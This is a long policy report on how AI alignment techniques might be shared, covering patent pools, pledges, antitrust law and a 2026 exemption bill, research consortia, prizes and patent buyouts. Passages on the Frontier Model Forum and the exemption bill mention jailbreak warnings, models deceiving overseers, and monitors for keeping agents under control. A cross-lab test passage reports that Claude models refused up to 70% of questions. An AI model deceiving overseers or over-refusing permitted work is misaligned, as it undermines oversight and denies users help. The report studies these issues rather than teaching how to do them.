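Both owners would earn more if both charged less, but neither will cut its fee alone. If the first owner cut its fee to $20,000, about 47 developers would buy. The second owner's income would rise to about $1.6 million, while the first owner's would fall to about $0.9 million. A pool solves this problem by selling both licences for one fee. The pool earns most by charging $50,000, which attracts 50 developers and brings in $2.5 million, so developers pay less and the owners earn more.

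A pool can also charge less than the fee that earns the most. *The public health impact of the Medicines Patent Pool* (Billette de Villemeur, Dequiedt and Versaevel, 2026) models a non-profit pool that sets the lowest fee at which the owners earn as much as they would separately. Here that fee is 33.3, and about 67 developers buy. The benefit grows with the number of owners. Ten separate owners would charge 90.9 in total and reach nine developers, while a non-profit pool could charge 9.1, reach 91 developers and pay the owners the same amount.

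The result reverses if the two methods are substitutes, so that a developer needs only one. If both owners charge 50, either can take all the customers by charging 49. Granting another licence costs almost nothing, so they undercut each other until the fee is close to zero and nearly all 100 developers have the monitor. A pool would end this competition and raise the fee back to 50.

| What developers need | Who sets the fee | Total fee ($ thousand) | Developers licensed | Owners' joint income |
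|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | Two separate owners | 66.7 | 33 | $2.2 million |
| Both methods | Pool seeking the most income | 50 | 50 | $2.5 million |
| Both methods | Non-profit pool | 33.3 | 67 | $2.2 million |
| Either method | Two competing owners | Near 0 | Nearly 100 | Near 0 |
| Either method | Pool seeking the most income | 50 | 50 | $2.5 million |

Regulators often can't tell which case they are looking at, so Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, suggest requiring that every owner stay free to license its patent outside the pool. They prove that this requirement changes the outcome only if the pool would otherwise leave society worse off. When developers need both methods, an owner gains nothing by selling its licence separately, because the buyer would still need the other one. When either method is enough, an owner can undercut the pool, and the fee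 falls again. Consistent with this reasoning, Lerner, Tirole and Strojwas (2003), in *Cooperative Marketing Agreements Between Competitors*, found that pools of substitutes were unlikely to let their members license independently.

The requirement fails if the owners quietly agree not to undercut each other. Gallini (2015) adds that even a pool of complements, meaning patents that users need together, may do harm when its members' own products compete with its licensees' products. Frontier developers would be in this position. They could set a high fee that raised smaller rivals' costs but cost them little, since they would be paying it to one another.

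The example also assumes many buyers who face a fixed price. A few large AI companies could negotiate a lump sum with each patent owner, so they might avoid much of the problem without a pool. Small developers are less able to negotiate this way.

### What earlier pools did to research

The first patent pool in US history, the Sewing Machine Combination, ran from 1856 to 1877. As theory predicts, it reduced the licence fees for nine patents that a manufacturer needed to build an up-to-date machine. But Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that the pool appears to have discouraged both patenting and technical progress, especially among its own members, even though theory suggests that lower fees and fewer lawsuits should encourage invention. They measured progress partly by how many stitches a machine could sew in a minute.

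Firms outside the pool paid higher fees than members and faced a greater risk of lawsuits, and new firms turned to inferior kinds of machine.

*Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) looked at 20 American industries in the 1930s. The government had largely stopped enforcing competition law to help the economy recover from the Depression, and companies formed pools for products as different as Phillips screws and cinema film. The study sorted 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 into narrow technical fields, then compared 433 fields that contained pooled patents with 828 closely related fields that did not.

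The two groups followed similar trends until the pools formed. Afterwards, each additional pooled patent in a field reduced applications there by about 14%, from an average of roughly 2.5 a year. The decline was 11% when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, so it was not limited to trivial applications. It was about 9% under another statistical method.

Outside firms filed about 97% of the patents, so most of the lost research was theirs. Lampe and Moser suggest that pools deterred outsiders because a dispute with one member might mean facing the whole group in court. Nearly all of the decline came from fields where the pool had combined patents from competing firms. This fits the argument about substitutes, although only 38 of the 433 fields had such pools.

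Colour film shows how a pool can slow research by its own members. In the early 1930s Kodak and Technicolor were each trying to replace Technicolor's expensive three-strip process with a single strip of film. They pooled their patents in 1934, and the work slowed. Soon after antitrust settlements dissolved the pool in 1948 and 1950, Kodak brought out a single-strip film. The share of films made in colour rose from 20% in 1950 to 58% in 1954, though competition from television may explain part of the increase.

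Sharing can also weaken the motive to invent. Sixteen of the 20 pools required members to contribute their new patents in related technologies. A member that must share its inventions with rivals, and will receive theirs, has reason to leave the research to them. Lampe and Moser cite an older study with the same criticism of the American aircraft pool of 1917.

These figures do not predict what a well-supervised pool would do today. Some of the 1930s pools were close to cartels. The glassmaking machinery pool held more than 600 patents, covered 94% of US glass containers and set production quotas. Evidence on more recent pools is mixed. Lampe and Moser cite work that found more innovation in compact discs after a pool formed, but less in optical disc drives. Video coding pools lowered licensing costs only while most patent owners joined the same pool.

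### The Medicines Patent Pool

The best evidence that a pool can widen use comes from medicine. Unitaid, a global health organisation, created the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010 to get HIV drugs to poorer countries sooner, and the pool has since expanded to other diseases. According to *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020), the pool draws up a list of priority drugs with the World Health Organization and other experts, then asks each patent owner for a licence. If the owner agrees, the pool invites generic manufacturers to apply for sublicences, which cover up to 131 low- and middle-income countries.

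Several manufacturers can hold a licence for the same drug, so they compete on price. Each must meet quality standards and obtain regulatory approval. More than 60% of the licences carry no royalty, and about 30% require the manufacturer to pay the patent owner a royalty, typically 5% of sales.

By the end of 2025, the Medicines Patent Pool had licensed 44 products from 22 companies, and its licensees had supplied 62 billion doses, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The pool estimates that its licences averted 62,000 deaths and saved $2.6 billion compared with what would probably have happened without them, which is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. The report also gives a figure of 2.2 million deaths averted, but this is a worse measure of what pooling achieved because it assumes that patients could not otherwise have had the medicines. Some would have obtained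 them anyway, at a higher price or through a licence that the owner negotiated directly.

Independent studies also find a benefit. Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, compared HIV drugs before and after they entered the pool. Adding a drug to the pool for a given country raised the generic share of purchases by about seven percentage points, according to UMass Amherst, Wang's university. *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on drug licensing, cites both this result and a study by Martinelli, Mina and Romito that put the increase at about 20%. The review also gives Wang's estimate that buyers gained $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, while running the pool cost $33 million.

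Galasso and Schankerman studied 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They found that a drug's entry into the pool made it more than five times as likely that a generic manufacturer held a licence for it in a given country. The pool might have chosen drugs that manufacturers already wanted, so they also compared pooled drugs with those the pool had negotiated for without success, and found a similar result.

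Sales rose much less than licensing. In the countries with sales data, which exclude sub-Saharan Africa, a licence became more than seven times as likely, but the chance that a licensee launched the drug rose by only 40%. The pool's licences cover many countries at once, and manufacturers launch in the few that look profitable. Patent owners also became less active in a country once their drug was in the pool. Counting the developers who sign up to an alignment pool could similarly exaggerate its success.

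The pool does not seem to have reduced research. Wang found a weak increase in follow-on clinical trials and drug approvals. Companies outside the pool ran more trials with the pooled drugs, while member companies put more of their effort into new drugs. This is roughly the opposite of what happened in the 1930s, perhaps because the pool exists to license outsiders cheaply rather than to defend its members against them.

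The royalty example explains little of this success. Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) point out that the pool has so far acted as a clearinghouse for licences to separate or competing drugs, and is only now moving towards products that need patents from several owners. It has worked mainly because it spares manufacturers many small negotiations, and because drug companies sell little in most of the countries covered and so give up little income there. The market for alignment techniques doesn't divide naturally in this way, because the developers whose use of a technique matters most compete with its inventor for the same customers.

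### The WHO's COVID-19 pool

That division mattered when the WHO opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool in May 2020. The WHO asked the owners of vaccines, treatments and tests to share patents, data and know-how with manufacturers everywhere. Pfizer's chief executive called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous".

Few owners contributed, and most of those that did were public institutions, such as Spain's national research council and the US National Institutes of Health. Medigen, a Taiwanese company, licensed its vaccine in 2023, after most of the demand had gone. None of the companies behind the most widely used vaccines took part. In 2024 the Korean company SD Biosensor licensed its rapid test to the WHO's successor programme. That licence may still prove useful, as a Nigerian manufacturer, Codix Bio, is now receiving the technology for malaria and HIV testing.

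Pfizer objected to the WHO's pool, but in 2021 it licensed its COVID-19 pill through the Medicines Patent Pool for 95 countries, which did not include its richest markets. A pill is also easier for another company to make than a vaccine, so Pfizer had less to teach. Pfizer probably accepted one pool and not the other mostly because the WHO asked companies for more help and gave less protection to their main source of income.

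### Pledges

A pledge is simpler than a pool because a patent owner can make one alone. In 2005 IBM promised not to enforce 500 of its patents against open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Lampe and Moser cite a study that found a modest increase in new firms in the technologies that IBM's patents covered. Software developers could already write the code they needed, so the risk of a lawsuit was one of the few obstacles they faced.

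The Eco-Patent Commons was a broader attempt. IBM, Nokia, Sony and Pitney Bowes founded it in 2008, other large companies joined, and together they let anyone use 248 patents on 94 environmental inventions. After it closed in 2016, Contreras, Hall and Helmers analyzed patent data and surveyed the participating companies. They found no sign that the pledge had made the inventions spread more widely.

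They attribute this partly to how the companies had set up the commons. Users did not have to register or report their use, so a company could not tell whether anyone had used its patents, and its managers had little to justify the expense of keeping them in force. The companies also did not have to explain the inventions or help anyone apply them. A business interested in a method for cleaning polluted groundwater, for example, would have had to find the patent and work out how to apply it without help. Companies may also have given away mostly patents they didn't need, though an invention of little use to its owner can still be valuable to someone else.

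In April 2020 a group of scientists and lawyers launched the Open COVID Pledge, under which companies let others use their intellectual property for free to fight the pandemic. Intel offered its entire portfolio of more than 72,000 patents, and Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft joined. But many of the patents had nothing to do with disease, and the large vaccine companies stayed out. Suing someone over an emergency ventilator would also have been terrible publicity, so the companies were mostly giving up lawsuits they would not have brought.

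In October 2020 Moderna pledged not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic lasted, but no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market. Moderna had not offered to teach anyone its manufacturing process, and a competitor would still have needed materials, a suitable factory, regulatory approval and possibly licences from other patent owners. In March 2022 Moderna narrowed its pledge to 92 poorer countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech for infringement. A company that invests because of a pledge therefore needs to know how long the pledge will last.

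The WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool tried to supply the missing know-how. From 2021 they helped Afrigen, a South African company, develop its own process for making messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines like Moderna's and teach it to others. According to the pool's annual report, all 13 manufacturers in the programme have received the training. The report names three that had completed a successful transfer by the end of 2025, and elsewhere gives the number that had reproduced the process in their own facilities as four.

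The manufacturers lacked know-how, but they also needed something else to sell because demand for COVID-19 vaccines had collapsed. The second phase of the programme is about finding them products. Even so, after several years of organised teaching, only a minority of the manufacturers could repeat the process themselves.

### What an alignment pool could contain

A patent pool for alignment techniques that opened today would have almost no patents to license, because frontier developers hold so few in this area. DeepMind's patent application on preserving skills a model has already learned might be worth including, but other patents would have to come from universities, small safety firms and future inventions.

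If patenting spreads, the pool should combine patents that developers need to use together. One licence could cover a training method, a test that checks its results and a monitor for the finished product. Two ways of keeping a chatbot honest while it learns to code are closer to substitutes, so their owners should compete. Many techniques will be hard to classify. For example, a developer might run two tests for deception if both were cheap but drop one if the price rose. Letting every owner also license outside the pool would limit the harm if the pool included substitutes by mistake.

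The example of colour film suggests that pooling could slow progress on alignment techniques that also improve the product. Competition gives companies a strong incentive to find better versions of RLHF, and a pool that shared every improvement with all its members would weaken that incentive. The risk is smaller for work with little commercial value, such as model organisms, because companies are not competing to do it. But a pool with low or zero fees would not fund that work.

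A pledge could stop a patent holder from demanding excessive fees if a safety standard later requires its technique. It would be more useful than most past pledges if it were permanent, applied to competitors and bound later buyers of the patents. It would increase research only by removing the fear of a lawsuit for those who want to improve the technique.

For most training methods, know-how and staff time matter more than permission to use them, as the history of RLHF suggests. Suppose a small developer would need eight months of an engineer's time to implement a new method on its own, but only two if an engineer who already knows the method helped for one month. If an engineer costs $100,000 a month, including computing, the help would cut the total cost from $800,000 to $300,000. Waiving a $50,000 licence fee would save a tenth as much.

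A pool of know-how could hold working code, training recipes with the exact mix of data, records of what failed, and human preference data where contracts allow. Once prepared, these cost almost nothing to copy. Engineers' time is harder to share, because an engineer who spends a month helping one developer can't spend it helping another. Inventors can give everyone permission at once, but somebody has to pay for each round of help, and a frontier developer has little reason to lend its best people to a competitor. Such exchanges also raise questions of competition law.

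An independent organisation could employ the engineers instead. Meridian Labs already does something like this for Petri, although a testing tool with published code needs less explanation than a training method. Donors could pay for it, as they partly do in medicine. The Medicines Patent Pool recently received its first philanthropic grant from Coefficient Giving, which is also a major funder of AI safety. The hardest part would be getting frontier developers to share their know-how. They are most likely to share methods that reduce risk without making a product more attractive, which other developers have the least commercial reason to adopt.

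## Can rival AI companies legally share safety knowledge with each other?

A pool of know-how would require frontier developers to teach their competitors, and competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) limits how competitors may cooperate. In the United States, two companies that exchange an alignment technique are probably acting legally, as long as they don't also agree on prices, customers or release dates. But their lawyers may want more certainty, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed a bill to provide it.

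### What the companies share now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and ways to exploit them, threats such as attempts to break into a company's systems, and new model abilities that could endanger the public. These are mostly warnings. If one member learns that a certain wording gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can tell the others, but each may still have to find its own way to block that request.

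Antitrust concerns have limited even these discussions. US developers accuse Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling their models, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The forum's members also do not include SpaceXAI or any startups.

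In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with apparent misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models made few errors in a test of whether models make up facts, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Each company got an outside assessment of its models and learned something about how the other tests, but neither taught the other how to fix the faults.

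At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of use, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Such contract terms can prevent exchanges that antitrust law allows, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

The newest collaboration includes Google DeepMind. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Lehane described the aim only as working together "to prioritize safety", so it is unclear whether the companies are sharing techniques or only warnings and test results.

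### When does cooperation break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, meaning that no reason can justify them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

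If three developers agreed to charge $30 a month for their chatbots and spend the extra income on safety, the agreement would be illegal per se, and the good cause would be no defence. If the same three exchanged a method for detecting when a model deceives its users, a court would apply the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The exchange might even increase competition, since each company could offer a more reliable product.

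A company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Companies that exchange techniques don't usually need this defence, because they remain free to compete on price and quality.

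But sharing a safety technique can be part of an illegal agreement. In 1955 US carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices free of charge. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the devices, and had thereby delayed cleaner cars. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Sharing alignment techniques is therefore legally safer if each company stays free to develop better ones and use them whenever it likes.

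Companies have reason to be cautious even when they would probably win in court. Customers who prove an antitrust violation can recover three times their losses. For example, a 1 in 200 chance of having to pay $1 billion in tripled damages is an expected loss of $5 million, plus legal fees. Sharing a technique with a competitor may earn a company nothing, so even this small risk could deter it.

### Why it is hard to get approval in advance

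In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines on how they judged collaborations between competitors. The guidelines weren't written for AI, but they gave companies some reassurance about how the agencies would view an exchange of safety knowledge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

The loss matters less for the largest developers than it may seem, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would almost certainly have exceeded the 20% market share limit for the guidelines' general safe harbour. A separate safe harbour for joint research had no market share limit, but it required at least three other independent research efforts that could compete with the joint project.

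A company can still ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" or the FTC for an advisory opinion, stating whether the agency would object to a plan. Just Security notes that these responses often take months. That delay may be acceptable for a long research project, but not when a company finds a dangerous fault in a method its competitors are using to train their next models.

Companies can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If they notify the government of a joint research venture and later lose an antitrust case over it, they face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Courts must also judge the venture by the rule of reason. But companies need a formal agreement before they can notify the government, so the act suits a planned joint laboratory better than informal calls between engineers.

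### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law, and two members of the House of Representatives backed it. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six "covered" risks:

- hostile countries stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in ways that seriously threaten national security
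- AI helping substantially to make or use chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down
- AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that could lead to one of these dangers
- weak security that could lead to one of these dangers or benefit a hostile country

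Companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks without asking or notifying anyone. But if they were sued, they would have to prove the exemption as a defence, by showing it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. "Exclusively" allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of what the companies did. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging information about prices and costs.

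The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an exchange that violated antitrust law. The exemption would not protect the companies if they failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the government showed that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall.

An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would have removed companies' protection if the Attorney General or the FTC decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the government to make its case to a court. This gives companies more certainty but makes misuse harder to stop.

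The bill's supporters also tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to enact. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September a source told Bloomberg that the Schiff–Banks bill was part of the defence bill, but Claims Journal, which carried the story, said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year. In November antitrust experts were still debating whether the companies needed an exemption.

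### Would the bill cover an alignment technique?

The bill's wording is broad enough to cover many alignment techniques, though it doesn't mention alignment. Its definition of assistance includes software, data and staff, so one company could send another its code or lend it an engineer. The fourth risk it lists includes deceptive or evasive behaviour by an AI system that weakens human control, a central concern of alignment research.

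Techniques that also improve the product, such as RLHF, are the main difficulty. A company that shared an improvement to RLHF would struggle to prove that commercial benefits were not a substantial part of the exchange.

| What one company gives another | Would the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| A warning that certain wording makes a model explain how to build a biological weapon | Almost certainly |
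| A test that catches models deceiving the people who oversee them | Very likely |
| An engineer who helps install a monitor to keep AI agents under control | Probably, since assistance includes staff |
| A way to keep a chatbot honest while it learns to code | Only if the dishonesty could weaken human oversight |
| General human preference data for RLHF | Probably not, since it mainly improves the product |

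The company that receives a technique must also use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Limiting other uses is simple enough for a test, because the company can restrict the code to its safety team. It is much harder for a training method, because the company sells the trained model and engineers can't forget what they have learned when they move to another project. The bill doesn't require companies to eliminate other uses, but courts would have to decide how much companies must limit them.

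The ban on exchanging cost information could also limit what companies share about safety techniques. Suppose a monitor makes a model 8% more expensive to run. A competitor deciding whether to adopt the monitor would want to know this, but the figure might count as cost information. The companies could withhold the figure, or an independent laboratory could measure and publish it.

Even with a clear exemption, the bill would not require anyone to share anything, and it would not override patents, contracts or other countries' competition laws. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British law could also apply when it exchanges safety knowledge.

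### Agreements to slow development

Sharing a technique is legally very different from agreeing to delay new models, though public debate often confuses the two. An agreement to delay could count as limiting output, which would make it illegal per se. The bill therefore treats delays separately. Companies could agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce a covered risk, but only if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

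This became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly supported it. Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, through a standards body or antitrust waivers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

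Nine days later, an antitrust lawsuit alleged that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm customers who pay for subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The lawsuit is about the speed of development, but it could discourage companies from sharing techniques. To win such a case, customers must show that the companies made an agreement, not merely that they behaved alike. Meetings between the companies' safety teams can help show that they had the opportunity to make one, so a cautious lawyer might advise against a meeting that is itself legal.

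The Trump administration has been hostile to an exemption for a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety as an excuse to keep others out. That accusation applies more to a joint slowdown, which could protect the leaders' position, than to sharing a technique that would help a smaller developer catch up on safety.

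### Is the law really what stops companies from sharing?

Supporters of the bill argue that legal uncertainty keeps researchers from having useful exchanges. In-house lawyers often can't approve an exchange without studying it closely, and a busy researcher may give up. Small companies can least afford the legal work. Just Security adds that new guidance from the agencies wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or state-law claims.

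There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the same two agencies found that companies were reluctant to warn each other about attacks, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. In 2015 Congress passed an exemption much like the one now proposed for AI. The exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law clearer.

The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle for AI companies is weaker. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, including off-the-record remarks by employees, and it is more comfortable for them to blame the law than to admit that they don't want to help a competitor. The *Just Security* article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also matter. The article is not neutral either, since it was written by people from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors on the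 legislation.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that the law allows rivals to cooperate a good deal on safety. Lehane said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and pointed to airlines, which have long cooperated in this way. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes.

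Other critics fear that an exemption would entrench the largest companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at Georgetown University that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. New rules could keep competitors out, and an exemption could let existing companies stop competing with each other.

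Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another suggested that a standards body could handle the problem under existing law. The Chamber asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities, so they might be less concerned about companies sharing safety techniques.

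Guidance seems the better first step for techniques. The agencies could confirm that companies may exchange tests, safety code and training methods if they do not discuss prices or release plans. Unlike the bill, guidance could also cover techniques that make a product more useful. Companies would still face some risk of private lawsuits, but a court would probably judge a genuine exchange by the rule of reason anyway.

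A company can also avoid most of the antitrust risk by publishing a technique on its own, because the law mainly restricts agreements. Companies then need to share privately only what they can't or won't publish, such as details that would help attackers or know-how that an engineer has to teach in person.

### What happened when chipmakers shared research

SEMATECH shows what rival companies can gain by sharing research and what they tend to hold back. Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed the research consortium in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it.

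In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested two explanations of what the consortium did. If it committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their total research spending should have risen. If it let them share results instead of repeating each other's work, their spending should have fallen. They compared members with other American chipmakers and found that joining reduced members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the second explanation.

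Companies that share research can spend less and still learn as much, because they avoid duplicating work. Suppose three AI developers would each spend $20 million building much the same test for deception. If they build it once and share it, they spend $20 million in total instead of $60 million, and all three have the test. But the study measured spending rather than discoveries, so it doesn't show whether SEMATECH's members avoided duplication or simply did less research.

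The developers in this example could spend the $40 million they save on making their models more capable instead of on neglected alignment research. Irwin and Klenow also point out that companies have good reason to pay for sharing themselves if it saves them money, in which case a government subsidy may lead to no additional research. Public money would do more for alignment if it came with a condition, such as requiring members to spend part of their savings on model organisms or other work with little commercial value.

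SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share their most valuable manufacturing know-how, so the consortium shifted from joint work on manufacturing methods to helping the suppliers that sold equipment to all the members. AI developers may similarly prefer to support a shared supplier of tests and monitors, such as Meridian Labs, rather than reveal their training recipes.

Chipmakers outside SEMATECH complained that it favoured large companies. SEMATECH also initially restricted how soon non-members could buy equipment it had helped develop, but later relaxed this policy. A similar delay would be worse for alignment techniques, since an outsider's unsafe model could harm everyone. An alignment consortium that takes public money should therefore share its results with non-members immediately.

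Some duplication is also worth keeping. OpenAI and Anthropic learned from testing each other's models partly because they had designed their tests separately. If every developer relied on one shared test, an unsafe model that passed it would go undetected by every developer.

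## Can prizes pay for alignment research?

Companies that share techniques avoid paying for the same work twice, but sharing gives them no new reason to develop techniques that earn them nothing. A prize can provide that reason and still leave the result free for every developer to use. Sponsors have offered mostly small prizes for alignment research since 2017. Their hardest task has been judging whether an entry works.

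### When a prize beats a patent or a contract

Suppose a technique would be worth $10 million to the public, and any competent team that spends $1 million looking for it has a 30% chance of finding it. The first team adds $3 million of expected value. A second helps only if the first fails, so it adds $2.1 million. The fourth adds just over $1 million and the fifth only about $720,000, less than the $1 million it spends. The best number of teams is therefore four, and a sponsor who knew these figures could hire that many.

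If the sponsor offered a $10 million prize instead, nine teams would enter, because each could still expect to win slightly more than the $1 million it spent. The chance of success would rise from 76% to 96%, but the five extra teams would spend $5 million to add $2 million of expected value. A prize equal to the full value of an invention can therefore be too large. A prize of $5.5 million would attract exactly four teams.

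Contracts do well in this example only because the sponsor knows so much. The economist Brian Wright published the first formal model of the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts in 1983, and *Prizes vs Patents* summarises its main lesson, which is that the best method depends on what the sponsor knows and what only the inventors know. A sponsor who knows what a technique is worth, but can't tell which teams are good, can offer a prize and let the teams judge their own chances. If only the inventor can see that something is worth inventing, a patent works better, because nobody has to describe the invention beforehand. For example, few sponsors in 2010 would have thought to offer a prize for training chatbots on human comparisons.

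A patent also sets the reward automatically, through what users will pay, though for alignment techniques that leaves out most of the public's benefit.

### Buying a patent and opening it to everyone

Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed a way to combine the two. The inventor gets a patent, and the government offers to buy it at a price based on an auction:

1. Firms submit sealed bids for the patent. Suppose they bid $12 million, $11 million, $9 million and $6 million.
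2. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner. Kremer suggests starting from the third-highest bid, which one reckless bidder can't distort much. If the highest bid in such auctions is usually a third above the third-highest, the estimate is $12 million.
3. The government multiplies the estimate by a fixed markup, because inventions usually benefit society more than their owners. With a markup of two, it offers $24 million.
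4. The inventor accepts the offer or keeps the patent.
5. If the inventor accepts, the government draws lots. Nine times out of ten, say, it lets everyone use the invention for free. Otherwise the highest bidder gets the patent and pays the second-highest bid, $11 million.

The lottery gives firms a reason to bid honestly, since a firm that bids too much may have to overpay and one that bids too little may miss a bargain. Without the lottery, firms would never have to pay, so they could bid anything.

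Kremer based the markup on studies of what research returns to society and to whoever paid for it. In one study of 17 innovations, the average return was 56% a year for society and 25% for the innovator. Kremer thought a markup of two was cautious and that the right figure might be above three.

A buyout could pay for some alignment techniques that a patent could not. One technique in an earlier example cost $100 million to invent, but a patent on it would have earned at most $60 million. A buyout at twice the patent's value would pay $120 million, and all three developers could use the technique. But because the buyout price is a multiple of what private buyers would pay, it would be zero for a method of building model organisms if companies would pay nothing for that method.

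Kremer thought the main danger was collusion. If the inventor in the example bribed three firms to bid $100 million each, the government's offer would rise to about $267 million, and the winning firm would have only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay. Rigging the auction would take three accomplices instead of one, as Slate noted, but frontier AI has only a handful of likely bidders. The government could base the price on sales instead, but the inventor might inflate those. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* models this problem, and *Prizes and Patents* (Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) finds that patents are still needed when inventors can manipulate such market signals.

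Kremer recommended trying buyouts on medicines first, because other firms can make most drugs cheaply once the patent is open. Opening the patent changes little if the inventor's know-how still gives the inventor a large cost advantage, as it would with many training methods.

Governments have bought out a few patents. In 1839 France bought the rights to the daguerreotype, the first practical form of photography, from Louis Daguerre and his partner for pensions of 6,000 and 4,000 francs a year. Daguerre had tried to sell the instructions privately for 200,000 francs but found no buyer. Within months of the purchase, translators had put his manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and chemistry.

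But free use may have favoured the wrong method. William Fox Talbot charged high fees in England for his rival process, which died out. About 20 years later, photographers adopted a new process that, like Talbot's, made prints from negatives. A sponsor that buys out one alignment technique could similarly draw developers away from a better one that still carries a fee.

### Stating the goal, setting the sum and being believed

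Anyone who offers a prize in advance has to define what would win it, set the amount, and convince researchers that the winner will be paid. Britain's longitude prize had trouble with the first and last.

In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. A clock could do this if it stayed accurate to within two minutes. John Harrison's was only about five seconds off when it reached Jamaica in 1762. The officials in charge suspected luck and ordered a second trial at sea, which the clock also passed. They paid half the money only after Harrison had explained how the clock worked, and they wanted proof that other people could make copies before they paid the rest. Harrison received most of the remainder in 1773, at the age of 80, after appealing to the king and Parliament.

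Kremer cites this as a case of an inventor struggling to collect a prize, but acknowledges that some scholars sympathise with the officials. The officials had good reasons to ask whether one success was luck and whether anyone else could repeat it, but they should have written these tests into the rules from the start. A sponsor should ask the same questions about an alignment technique.

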